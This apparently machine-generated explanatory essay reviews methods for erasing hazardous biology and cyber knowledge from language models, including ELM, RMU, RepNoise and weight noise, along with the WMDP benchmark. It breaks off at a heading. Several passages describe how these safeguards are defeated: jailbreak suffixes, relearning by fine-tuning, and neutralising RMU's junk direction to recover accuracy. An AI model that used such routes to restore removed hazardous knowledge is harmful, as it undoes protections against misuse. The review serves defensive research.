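# Does erasing hazardous knowledge from a language model work better than adding noise to it?

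## What is being compared, and what would count as an improvement

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Researchers first worked on it to protect privacy, by removing one person's data from a model without training a new one. It is now also used to remove knowledge from large language models that could help someone make a pathogen more virulent or break into a computer network. Some methods replace the knowledge with something close to randomness, and others run the training process in reverse. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) instead trains the model towards the output of a model without that knowledge. Whether this works better depends on what counts as an improvement and on who is trying to get the knowledge back.

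A language model's parameters, or weights, are several billion numbers that are learned during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. Each layer of the model computes intermediate values, called activations, that depend on the input text. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit a real text. It is the sum, over the text, of −log p(the token that actually came next). Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters against its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts. Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter takes fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weight matrices and trains only a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices.

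### Why refusal is not enough, and against whom

Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge stays in the model, and people keep finding prompts that get around the refusal. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested Yi-34B, an openly available chat model that had refused to explain how to make influenza more virulent. It answered after an automated search found, in fewer than 50 steps, a string of nonsense to add to the question. A model without the knowledge could not have answered. Developers could also filter hazardous texts out before training, but that requires a new training run, and anyone able to fine-tune the model can put the material back.

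How complete the removal must be depends on what the adversary can touch. For someone who can only send prompts to a model on a company's servers, knowledge that no prompt brings out is as good as gone, even if it is still in the weights. The difficulty is that nobody can try every prompt. RMU, an unlearning method that randomises activations, held up against many automated attacks and then fell to jailbreaks that people wrote by hand, as Deeb and Roger (2024) note in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

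Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model by uploading training examples, without seeing the weights. A customer could upload hazardous text, but the company can run the unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning, immediately before the model goes into service.

A method that is adequate for a hosted model can be nearly worthless once the weights are public, because an adversary can then fine-tune the model as often as they like and keep the best result. Li and colleagues did not aim for RMU to withstand this, and when they fine-tuned an RMU model on cybersecurity texts, its score on hazardous questions recovered. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that several well-known methods also failed on biology questions. None of them prevented relearning after enough tries at the learning rate (the size of each training step).

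Even successful removal has a downside, because defenders also use much of this knowledge, especially in cybersecurity. Li and colleagues suggest that companies keep the original model for vetted users and give everyone else the unlearned one.

### What the benchmarks measure

The usual test of forgetting is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published together with RMU. It has 3,668 four-option questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Random guessing scores about 25%. The biology questions cover topics such as the history of bioweapons, viral genetics and research that makes existing pathogens more dangerous. The cybersecurity questions cover the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to what the intruder does once inside, and the chemistry questions range from buying materials to deploying a weapon.

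The benchmark is a proxy because a public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard. Its questions cover knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or forms part of the dangerous knowledge, and experts removed any they judged sensitive. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test set. Zephyr-7B, a small chat model used throughout this literature, scored about the same on them as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that scores on the proxy reflect hazardous knowledge, though it comes from one model and one unlearning method.

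A low score suggests that a model lacks the facts, but a model too damaged to handle the multiple-choice format will also score near 25%, because the scoring takes whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the model's answer. A high score does not show that the model could combine the facts into a working plan.

Unlearning experiments also need a forget set, which is text representing the knowledge the model should lose, and a retain set, which is text representing the knowledge it should keep. In the biology experiments with RMU, the forget set consists of scientific papers that the question writers drew on, and the retain set is general text from Wikipedia. Neither set contains the questions, so a fall in the WMDP score means that the unlearning has carried over from the papers to the questions.

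Utility, meaning how well the model still does everything else, is usually measured by two benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, and in MT-Bench another language model grades answers in a conversation of several turns. Average scores can hide damage to knowledge close to the target. After RMU, Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but its score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is the level of guessing. For this reason, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, divided the retained material into text from the same field as the forget set and general text. Among the 12 methods they tested, those with similar forgetting scores caused quite different patterns of collateral damage.

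### Three things that go by the name of noise

Weight noise is the simplest method. It adds a random number to every parameter, θ′ = θ + ε, where ε comes from, for example, a normal distribution of a chosen width. The method uses no text and does not distinguish virology from French grammar, so which abilities suffer most depends on how fragile each one is.

Activation noise methods use ordinary gradient training to make the model's activations on forget-set text random. RMU trains them toward one fixed random vector, and Representation Noising (RepNoise) trains them toward a Gaussian distribution.

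A random target for outputs applies to the next-token probabilities rather than the activations, so the model learns to predict at random on forget-set text. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, describe a version that trains the model towards a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), who introduced ELM in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, tried another version as a check on their method. They replaced ELM's target with a random vector and left the rest of the training unchanged.

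Activation noise and random output targets are directed at the forget set, unlike weight noise, which is not directed at any particular data. If ELM beats weight noise, the result may therefore show only that it helps to direct the change at the forget set. If ELM beats a random output target under the same training, its choice of output target explains some of the improvement.

A "defined target" here means a description of the output the model should produce once the knowledge is gone. Gandikota and colleagues object that methods which randomise activations or reverse gradients have no clear target for how the model should behave afterwards. The objection would be wrong if any exact specification counted as a target, because RMU's vector is as exactly specified as anything in ELM. But nobody derived that vector from what a model without the knowledge would write.

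### Four senses of "better"

Gandikota and colleagues judge an unlearned model on four criteria: innocence (forgetting the hazardous knowledge), specificity (utility on other subjects), seamlessness (fluency when someone raises the erased subject) and robustness (resistance to attempts to recover the knowledge). A method can do well on one criterion and poorly on another.

Making a model forget hazardous knowledge is easy if it can lose its general knowledge too. When Gandikota and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B without the part of ELM that protects the retain set, the model scored 24.3% on WMDP's biology questions and 23.6% on MMLU, both close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

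The measure of fluency is reverse perplexity. The unlearned model answers WMDP questions in free text, and a different language model scores how predictable that text is. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. But predictable text can be meaningless. A variant of ELM with random targets scored 9.5, against 11.0 for the full method, even though its sample answer is a single meaningless word repeated with rising numbers. Reverse perplexity is therefore best read alongside samples of the text.

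The main robustness test in the same work searches for hostile prompts, much like the search that broke Yi-34B's refusal. A model can pass such a test and still output hazardous knowledge after fine-tuning, as the model trained with RMU did, so resistance to prompts and resistance to fine-tuning should be measured separately.

### Suppressed or removed

Suppressing knowledge stops the model from expressing it without removing it from the weights. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) draw a related distinction, warning that taking the influence of training data out of the parameters is a different goal from keeping content out of the outputs. *SoK* (2025), an overview of the field, classifies methods by whether their designers intended removal or suppression, and treats suppression as more pragmatic because full removal is hard to guarantee.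 However, a method meant to remove knowledge may only suppress it.

Deeb and Roger define exactly what it means to remove a fact that nobody could infer from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If Y is the answer, θ the weights after the original training, and U the unlearning process, then U has removed the fact if and only if the mutual information I(U(θ), Y) is zero. This means that the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different if the true answer had been the other year. Nobody can compute this mutual information for a real model, so researchers need indirect evidence.

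One natural standard for comparison is an oracle model, which is trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Training one is usually too expensive for large models. Bogen and colleagues stress that a model can generalise to content it never saw, so even an oracle may know some of the unwanted material. It may also score above 25% on WMDP, because sound general knowledge of biology will rule out some wrong options.

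The other source of evidence is the relearning attack, in which researchers fine-tune the unlearned model and check whether the lost knowledge returns. However, the fine-tuning could teach the subject again. To avoid this, Deeb and Roger collect facts that do not help anyone guess one another, unlearn all of them, fine-tune the model on 628 and test it on 157 others. If accuracy on the 157 recovers, the information must still have been in the weights. If it does not, the facts may be gone, or the attack may have been too weak.

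The recovery fraction puts a number on this. It is the share of the lost accuracy that an attack restores:

(after attack − before attack) / (original − before attack)

Suppose a model scores 65% on WMDP's biology questions, 30% after unlearning and 58% after a relearning attack. It lost 35 points and the attack restored 28, so the recovery fraction is 28/35, or 80%. Deeb and Roger instead report a "recovery rate", which is the unlearned model's accuracy after the attack divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. If the original model stayed at 65%, the recovery rate in this example would be 58/65, or 89%. Even a model that still scored 25% after the attack, the level expected from guessing, would have a recovery rate of 38%. Their figure of at least 88% for knowledge from pretraining is therefore not a recovery fraction.

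The recovery fraction can also mislead. If a method lowers accuracy from 65% to 60% and an attack brings it back to 62%, the recovery fraction is only 40%, though nearly all the knowledge was available throughout. The accuracy after the attack should therefore be reported too. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that Zephyr-7B answered 26% of WMDP's biology questions correctly after unlearning with NPO, a method that trains directly against the forget-set text. Fine-tuning on 60 samples from the forget set raised that to 63%, about what Li and colleagues had measured for the same model before any unlearning. Sixty samples seem too few to teach the subject from nothing, so NPO had probably suppressed most of the missing knowledge rather than erased it.

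The question is whether, at equal utility, a method with a defined target leaves less recoverable knowledge than noise does. Utility must be equal because any method can push WMDP accuracy down to 25% by wrecking the model. The noise control is therefore a model damaged at random until it has lost as much utility as the unlearned one. We measure recoverable knowledge because a model can score low before an attack while all the knowledge is still in its weights. A company that serves its model only from its own servers might reasonably care more about fluency, or about accuracy before any attack. The evidence could favour ELM on those measures without settling whether it leaves less recoverable knowledge than noise.

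## Noise added to the weights

In its plainest form, weight noise draws the number added to each parameter independently from the same normal distribution:

θ′ = θ + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise is isotropic, with the same expected size in every direction, and its standard deviation σ is the method's only setting. A more careful method should beat it.

### What untargeted noise does to the loss

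Suppose a model had only one parameter, at the bottom of a valley in the loss with second derivative h. Moving the parameter by a small amount ε would raise the loss by about ½hε², so the same step raises the loss more in a narrow valley, where h is large, than in a wide, flat one. For a model with billions of parameters, the Hessian H replaces h. H is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, and each entry on its diagonal gives the curvature along one parameter.

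For small noise, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀε + ½ εᵀHε

where g is the gradient. Now average over many draws of the noise. The term gᵀε averages to zero because each random number is as likely to be positive as negative. The last term is half the sum of H_ij ε_i ε_j over all pairs of parameters. Draws for different parameters are independent, so the products of different draws also average to zero, while each ε_i² averages to σ². Only the diagonal of the Hessian remains:

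expected rise in loss ≈ (σ²/2) × tr(H)

The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the diagonal entries, or the total curvature.

The loss on the forget set and the loss on the retain set are different functions of the same parameters, so each has its own Hessian:

expected rise on the forget set ≈ (σ²/2) × tr(H_forget)

expected rise on the retain set ≈ (σ²/2) × tr(H_retain)

More noise does more damage to both sets, but the ratio of the damage depends only on the two traces, because σ cancels. Untargeted noise therefore damages the forget set more only if the loss is more sharply curved there.

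In an invented example where the traces are 1.2 for the forget set and 1.0 for the retain set, noise with σ = 0.1 raises the average loss per token by 0.006 on the forget set and 0.005 on the retain set. Doubling σ quadruples both increases, to 0.024 and 0.020. If the approximation still held for much larger noise, raising the forget loss by 0.6 would raise the retain loss by 0.5. This would be a poor trade-off, because perplexity would grow by a factor of 1.82 on the forget set and 1.65 on the retain set.

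Real traces could differ by more than this, but there is no obvious reason to expect a large gap. The model uses much of the same machinery for grammar, vocabulary and general reasoning to predict a virology paper and a Wikipedia article, and noise damages that machinery for both. The approximation also fails once the noise is large. With enough noise the model guesses on every subject, so if untargeted noise is selective at all, it must be at moderate values of σ. Benchmark scores also may not follow the loss closely. A multiple-choice answer changes only when another letter becomes the most probable, so the loss can rise before the WMDP score changes.

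### Scaling the noise by what the retained data needs

Giving different parameters different amounts of noise can change the ratio of the rise in forget-set loss to the rise in retain-set loss. If parameter i gets independent noise with variance s_i, the expected rise in loss is half the sum of s_i × H_ii, where H_ii is the curvature of the loss with respect to that parameter. Suppose an invented model has two parameters. Parameter A has a curvature of 1.0 on the forget set and 0.1 on the retain set, and parameter B has 0.2 and 0.9. Equal noise on both parameters gives a ratio of 1.2 to 1, while noise on A alone gives 10 to 1.

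In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) derived a rule for how much noise to add to each parameter. They wanted to protect even against an attacker who can inspect the weights, so they compared the scrubbed weights with those of a network that had never seen the forget set. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The best noise minimises the loss on the retained data plus λ times this divergence, so a larger λ favours forgetting over accuracy.

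For a single parameter with curvature b on the retained data, noise of variance s raises the retained loss by ½bs. The noise also has to hide the gap between the trained parameter and the value that retraining would have given. If that gap has variance σ_h², the remaining divergence is σ_h²/(2s). Minimising ½bs + λσ_h²/(2s) gives s = √(λσ_h²/b). The standard deviation is the square root of that, which is where the fourth roots in their formula come from:

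S(θ) = θ + (λσ_h²)^(1/4) F^(−1/4) n, with n ~ N(0, I)

F is the Fisher information of the retained data, which replaces the Hessian because computing the Hessian of a deep network takes too much computation. For one parameter, it is the average squared slope of an answer's log-probability with respect to that parameter, taken over retained examples and answers sampled from the model's predictions. A parameter that matters more to the retained data has higher Fisher information and gets less noise. The noise depends only weakly on F, since a parameter with sixteen times the Fisher information gets noise half as wide.

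In the two-parameter example, with these curvatures as the Fisher values, the rule gives A three times as much noise variance as B and raises the ratio from 1.2 to about 2.7. The ratio stays well below 10 because the formula uses only the retained data. The rule also adds a lot of noise to parameters that matter to neither set, where it has no effect on either.

The experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Golatkar and colleagues made small image classifiers forget either a whole category or 100 images from one category. When they removed a category from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, Fisher noise raised the error on that category to 100%, the same as retraining. Test error was 23.7%, against 21.1% for the retrained network. Reversing the gradient also raised the error on the category to 100% and did less damage elsewhere, but that network relearned the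 category very quickly, and faster than the noised network did.

Slower relearning is a good sign, but general damage to the network could explain some of it. Fisher noise also raised the error on the retained training images from zero to 2.6% when a category was removed, and to 8.0% when only 100 images were removed. A network with damage throughout may be slow to learn anything, and the comparison had no control with equal damage in random places. The theoretical bound does not settle the matter either, because it allows up to 33,400 nats of remaining information about the 100 CIFAR-10 images, or roughly 480 bits per image.

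These networks also had an advantage that language models lack. Golatkar and colleagues first trained them on other images and introduced the images to be forgotten only during fine-tuning, so the trained weights were close to those that retraining without those images would have produced. The method relies on this closeness because it adds noise without first adjusting the weights. A language model learns much of its hazardous knowledge during pretraining, and nobody knows how far its weights are from those of a model that never saw the material.

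Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) later reduced this distance directly by shifting the weights towards those of a network trained only on the retained data. They then added noise, and needed less of it because of the shift. In *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2021) tested a similar combination on logistic regression. They used a Newton step, which divides the gradient by the curvature to move towards the new minimum, and then added Fisher-scaled noise. Of the three approaches they compared, this one's accuracy on the deleted data was generally closest to that of full retraining. They also point out that large noise without a Fisher matrix to guide it removes information indiscriminately. But none of their datasets had more than 3,072 features, and the Newton step requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter.

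### Resetting parameters

Another approach is to reset parameters to random values instead of adding noise to them. The difficulty is choosing which parameters to reset. In *Attack and Reset for Unlearning*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2024) choose them using adversarial noise, which consists of small changes to an image, computed from the model's gradients, that push the model towards a wrong answer. They study image classifiers made up of layers of filters, small groups of weights that each respond to a local pattern. For each image in the forget set, they compute the adversarial noise and compare the gradients that the image and the noise produce at each filter. They take a small difference as a sign that the filter is tied to the forget set, so they reset the half of the filters with the smallest differences and then fine-tune the network on the retained images.

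The tests used two sets of face photographs. One network estimates age groups from the MUFAC photographs, and another recognises attributes such as smiling in the MUCAC photographs. The score combines test accuracy with how badly an attacker does at telling forgotten images from images the network never saw.

| How the filters were chosen | MUFAC score | MUCAC score |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial noise | 79.01 | 93.17 |
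| "Random" noise | 78.31 | 93.05 |
| Largest gradients on the forget set | 78.80 | 92.99 |
| At random | 76.73 | 92.58 |

Jung and colleagues conclude that random noise works less well for finding the right parameters because it does not capture the patterns in the forget set. The evidence for this is thin, because adversarial noise led random noise by 0.7 points on one dataset and 0.1 on the other, while the standard deviations between runs ranged from about 0.5 to 1.1. They had also trained their "random" noise on the forget set to reduce the network's error, so it was not random in the ordinary sense.

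The more useful comparison is the last row of the table, where resetting half the filters at random and then fine-tuning beat every established unlearning method on the MUFAC test. The best of those methods scored 74.51. Most of the benefit on this test seems to come from resetting and fine-tuning, and only a little from choosing the filters well. A high score also doesn't prove that the information was removed. A network retrained without the forgotten faces scored only 64.19 on MUFAC, partly because it was much less accurate and partly because the attacker did better against it than against the reset network.

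### Noise combined with a reversed gradient

More recent work on images adds noise during unlearning. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, blend a little of a freshly randomised network into the weights at every training step. In the same step, they lower the loss on the retained images and raise it on the images to be forgotten. They argue that the random weights make it harder to minimise the loss on the forgotten images again, because that loss then curves more unevenly, sharply in some directions and barely in others.

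Their measure of success is relearning convergence delay. They fine-tune the unlearned model on the forget set and add up, over all steps, how far the loss is above its final value. Slower relearning gives a larger total, but so does a higher starting loss, even if the model recovers in the same number of steps. The measure therefore mixes resistance to relearning with the initial damage.

The noise helped in image classifiers. Tran and Woo removed a random half of the training images from a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, then measured its average gap from a retrained network in accuracy and resistance to a privacy attack. The gap was smaller with noise alone (0.026) than with the reversed gradient alone (0.031). Using both gave a gap of 0.028, no improvement on noise alone. The versions with noise also had high relearning delays.

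The results were different for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Adding noise to ESD, an existing method for removing a concept, cut the nudity score from 0.413 to 0.224 on prompts that tend to produce nudity. But the model also relearned the concept slightly faster, with the relearning delay falling from 538 to 524, and to 517 with the reversed gradient as well. These figures conflict with the abstract's claim of resistance to relearning for generative models. Tran and Woo suggest that the optimiser they had to use for Stable Diffusion may be responsible.

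### Noise with a guarantee

Certified unlearning uses noise for a different purpose. The aim is to add just enough randomness that nobody can tell the unlearned model from one retrained without the deleted data. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, use the standard definition. Let U be the records to delete and R the records to keep. Unlearning and retraining both involve randomness, so each produces a probability distribution over possible models. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set W of possible models,

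Pr[unlearned model in W] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in W] + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. In this definition ε is a number that limits the difference, unrelated to the noise vector in the earlier formulas. The retrained model goes through the same noise step with nothing to delete. The condition must hold for every R and every U of up to m records.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, and an attack on the retrained model succeeds 1% of the time. The same attack can succeed at most about 1.11% of the time against the unlearned model, whatever type of attack it is. No other approach in this section offers as strong a guarantee. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) note in *The Unseen Threat* that the guarantee survives any further processing of the model, which includes fine-tuning. A relearning attack on a certified model would thus work almost exactly as well as the same attack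 on a model that never saw the data.

The amount of noise depends on sensitivity, which is how far the weights can move when the data changes. Many methods borrow their noise levels from differential privacy, a framework for training models whose output reveals almost nothing about any single record. Differential privacy must allow for the worst case over all possible datasets. Heinzler and colleagues point out that unlearning needs less, because the unlearned and retrained models share the same retained data. They define the retain sensitivity of R as the largest change in output that adding up to m records to R, and then unlearning them, could leave behind. It is enough to set

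σ = (retain sensitivity / ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

The median is a simple example. Suppose an odd number of incomes, each between 0 and 1,000,000, has a median of 30,000, with neighbouring values of 29,000 and 31,000. Adding one more income can move the median by at most 500. In the worst dataset, with half the values at each end of the range, one record can move it by 500,000. Noise based on the retained data can therefore be a thousand times smaller in this example and still provide the same guarantee. Heinzler and colleagues prove similar reductions in noise for several classical problems, including principal component analysis and support vector machines.

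### Why the guarantee does not reach a language model's knowledge

A certificate covers a specific list of records, but hazardous knowledge is spread throughout the training data. The papers in RMU's forget set, for example, cover a subject that also appears in textbooks, lecture notes and forum posts. A developer could delete those papers with a perfect certificate and still have a model that had learned the same facts from other texts. To cover every relevant passage, someone would have to find them all, and the deleted set could become too large for a useful bound.

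Deep networks also lack a usable bound on sensitivity, which is how far the result moves when the data changes. Mathematicians can work this out for a median or a linear model, but they have no such formula for training a deep network, and two runs on the same data can end at quite different weights. Hsu and colleagues note that the usual certificates assume either that the training loss has a unique minimum or that training settles into a unique distribution over models, which may not hold for complex models. The improvement from Heinzler and colleagues also requires the full retained dataset at the time of unlearning, and they leave open how to compute the sensitivity efficiently.

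Even if the sensitivity were known, the noise required might ruin the model. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 9.7 times the retain sensitivity. Every parameter receives noise with that standard deviation, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a model with seven billion parameters, the noise vector would be about 800,000 times as long as the largest shift it has to hide. The damage to performance on the retained data would then depend, by the curvature formula, on the total curvature across all seven billion directions.

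One weaker check is to test whether the unlearned and retrained models behave alike on the forget set, but agreement on those exact examples can be misleading. Hsu and colleagues found that an unlearned image classifier may still recognise a slightly altered version of a forgotten image when a retrained one does not. In their CIFAR-10 tests, this affected more than 7% of the forgotten images. Rewording a question might expose the same weakness in a language model, though their experiments covered only images.

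### The missing test on WMDP

No published study appears to have compared plain weight noise with RMU, ELM or a gradient-based method on WMDP. Some work on language-model unlearning does add noise to the weights, but only in combination with other steps, such as during gradient-based training or before distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. Those experiments do not show what noise would do by itself. The image results are not a substitute, since they concern particular pictures or categories in much smaller networks, or a single visual concept in an image generator.

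The claim that ELM works better than weight noise is therefore plausible but untested. The curvature formula suggests that untargeted noise would be a weak baseline, since it can raise the loss more on the forget texts than on the retain texts only to the extent that their traces differ. Nobody seems to have published those traces for WMDP's forget and retain texts. They could be estimated with little compute by adding small random noise to several copies of Zephyr-7B and measuring how much the loss rises on each set of texts.

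## Noise as a target for the model's activations

RMU and RepNoise both aim to scramble the model's activations on hazardous text and leave the model unchanged on other text. Gradient training determines where the randomness goes in these methods, which is not the case with weight noise.

### RMU's two losses

Zephyr-7B represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each of its 32 layers reads this vector and adds something to it, and the model predicts the next token from the final vector. RMU works on the vector at one fairly early layer.

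Before training, the developer draws a random vector u of length 1 and multiplies it by a constant c. The result, c·u, is the target for every token of every forget text, and it stays the same throughout training. RMU then minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

forget loss = average of ‖a − c·u‖² over the tokens of the forget texts

retain loss = average of ‖a − a₀‖² over the tokens of the retain texts

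total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here a is the activation in the model being trained, a₀ is the activation for the same token in a frozen copy of the original model, and ‖·‖² is the squared length of a vector. A larger α keeps the activations on the retain texts closer to those of the original model.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 6.5, which makes the target (3.9, 5.2). A forget-text token with the activation (1, 0) has a squared distance from the target of 2.9² + 5.2², or about 35.5. A retain-text token that has drifted from (0, 1) to (0.1, 1) has a squared distance of only 0.01 from its original activation, but multiplying by α = 1,200 raises this to 12, so even a slight change on ordinary text adds substantially to the loss.

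At the first step the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the retain loss is zero and only the forget loss moves the weights. Once the model's activations on ordinary text start to drift from the copy's, the retain loss pulls them back. Together, the two losses favour a model that adds a large fixed vector to its activations when the text looks hazardous and leaves them unchanged otherwise.

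In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to Zephyr-7B at layer 7 with these values of c and α. They trained for 500 steps and changed the weights of only the target layer and the two before it. No score moved by more than 0.8 points on eight benchmarks that covered subjects such as common sense, truthfulness and school science, so the damage on text unrelated to the forget set is small.

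Deeper layers need a larger constant c for unlearning to work. A later variant, Adaptive RMU, replaces the single constant with a multiple of the original activation's length.

### How random the target is

The direction of u is arbitrary, and another draw would presumably work as well. But u stays fixed during training, which gives the model a target it can reach. The model could not learn to produce random activations with this loss. If the developer drew a new u at every step, the average squared distance would be smallest when the activation equalled the mean of all the targets, which is zero for directions drawn uniformly. Activations on hazardous text would then shrink towards zero instead of becoming random.

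Even the single draw of u favors some directions over others. In the version that Huu-Tien and colleagues describe, each entry of u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so no entry is negative. The average product of two independent entries is 1/4 and the average square of one entry is 1/3, so two such vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two vectors drawn uniformly from all directions in 4,096 dimensions would be almost at right angles.

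The model also learns during training when to produce the vector. It can scramble its activations on virology papers only if it can still distinguish them from Wikipedia articles. So unlike adding noise to the weights, RMU works only if the model retains some knowledge of the subject.

Huu-Tien and colleagues show that the curvature formula for weight noise also holds for small Gaussian noise added to an activation, with the Hessian taken with respect to the activation. From this they argue that RMU has much the same effect as methods that directly raise the loss on the forget set. The argument is only a loose guide, because the shift RMU produces is neither small nor zero on average.

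### RepNoise and the resistance to harmful fine-tuning

Domenic Rosati and colleagues introduced Representation Noising in 2024 to make a public chat model resist fine-tuning on harmful answers while remaining trainable on harmless tasks. Their harmful texts were mostly answers to dangerous or abusive requests, and they were not trying to remove knowledge of an academic subject such as virology.

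The loss has three parts:

total loss = stability loss + α × noise loss − β × loss on harmful text

The stability loss preserves the model's behaviour on harmless text. The last term has a minus sign, so minimising the total raises the model's loss on harmful text. This reverses the training gradient for that text, so RepNoise is only partly a noise method.

The noise loss measures how far the activations on harmful text are from a standard Gaussian distribution:

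noise loss = KL( p(a | harmful text) ‖ N(0, I) )

Nobody can calculate this divergence exactly from a batch of texts, because the distribution of activations has no known formula. Rosati and colleagues use a substitute called the maximum mean discrepancy. It takes a similarity function k, which is close to 1 for two nearby vectors and close to 0 for distant ones, and compares a batch of activations a with a batch of Gaussian samples g:

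discrepancy² = average k(a, a′) + average k(g, g′) − 2 × average k(a, g)

The discrepancy is zero when the activations and the Gaussian samples have the same distribution, and positive when the activations resemble one another more than they resemble the Gaussian samples.

RMU sets a target at one layer, whereas RepNoise applies the noise loss throughout the model. The idea is that harmful fine-tuning is slower when it has to rebuild useful activations from noise than when the activations already contain what the attacker needs. In the original experiments, resistance to harmful fine-tuning depended on how many layers RepNoise changed. Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate or more data could still defeat RepNoise.

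Activations can match a Gaussian distribution and still carry information about the text. Suppose the model maps each of 1,000 harmful texts to its own point in a Gaussian cloud. The noise loss would be close to zero because the points together would look like noise, but anyone who knew the mapping could tell from a single activation which text had produced it. RMU's target is stricter. If every forget-text token had exactly the activation c·u at the target layer, no one could tell from that activation which token it was.

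However, the knowledge is in the weights, so a method could make every activation on hazardous text uninformative at one layer without changing the knowledge stored in later layers.

### One direction carries much of RMU's effect

On hazardous prompts, the original Zephyr-7B and the RMU version have nearly the same activations up to the target layer, where they suddenly diverge and the RMU model's vectors become much longer. The random component then dominates the input to the later layers, and the model outputs gibberish, such as a long run of line breaks.

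One test is to neutralise only that component. In Zephyr-7B, with one "junk" direction for each subject, this makes the text fluent again. It also restores about 71% of the lost accuracy on WMDP's biology questions and about 45% on its cybersecurity questions. Not all the answers return to what they were, and some are fluent but wrong.

Huu-Tien and colleagues ran a stronger version, with a separate direction for each layer, on their own RMU model. A replication on an RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model of similar size, showed a smaller but still large recovery.

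| Model and questions | Original | After RMU | Direction neutralised | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 64.5% | 28.0% | 61.2% | 91% |
| Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | 44.3% | 28.6% | 39.8% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, biology | 73.2% | 28.0% | 53.9% | 57% |

As a control, the replication on Llama neutralised random directions. This produced no significant recovery, so the gain does not come from just any disturbance to the model. MMLU scores stayed flat, which rules out a general improvement in answering multiple-choice questions. The replication also tested whether the model had merely learned to refuse, using ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU designed to survive later fine-tuning. Neutralising the direction responsible for refusals cut the variant's refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but its biology score did not recover. Neutralising the junk direction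 instead restored 61% of its lost accuracy.

Huu-Tien and colleagues took the directions from cybersecurity text, yet neutralising them also restored most of the biology score. This may be because RMU draws vectors with no negative entries, so two separate draws would already point in similar directions.

These experiments are better evidence about where the knowledge is located than about what an attacker would do. They use a direction found by comparing the unlearned model with the original, and an attacker who has the original doesn't need to repair the unlearned one.

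### Where the missing knowledge is

The training set-up implies that much of the knowledge remains. If RMU changes the weights of only three of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers, the other 29 are identical to the original model's, and whatever they store about virology is still there. These layers cannot use it normally because the vector they receive contains little besides c·u.

The part that does not return when the direction is neutralised needs another explanation. The released implementation of RMU trains only the matrices that determine what certain neurons add to the activation, not the ones that determine when those neurons respond. Neurons that used to contribute something useful on hazardous text may now contribute the random vector, and blocking that vector would not restore their original contribution. This would be real damage to stored knowledge, but preliminary experiments to test this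 explanation were inconclusive.

Much of this remaining part is recoverable too. Fine-tuning the RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised its biology score from 28.1% to 69.5%, a recovery fraction of 92%. The problems contain no virology, so the information must have come from the weights. Its MMLU score fell from 62.5% to 59.2% during the same fine-tuning, so a general improvement cannot explain the rise.

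Unrelated text does not always work this well. Huu-Tien and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on Wikipedia text, and the scores stayed well below those of the original model, possibly because Wikipedia text was also the retain set. RMU had already kept the model's activations on that kind of text close to the original, so fine-tuning had little to correct.

Multiple-choice scores may overstate how much knowledge returns when the junk direction is neutralised. A small check of written answers covered questions that the RMU version of Llama got right only after this was done. The explanation supported the correct answer in 40% of cases, did not support it in 23%, and contradicted it or made no sense in 37%. But explanations were also contradictory or nonsensical for 37% of the questions that the unlearned model had answered correctly all along, compared with about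 7% for the original model. RMU seems to have damaged the model's ability to explain its answers on this subject, and neutralising one direction did not repair that.

Even allowing for this, RMU mostly changes a few early layers so that the rest of the model can't use hazardous knowledge, rather than removing the knowledge.

### The adversary that RMU was meant for

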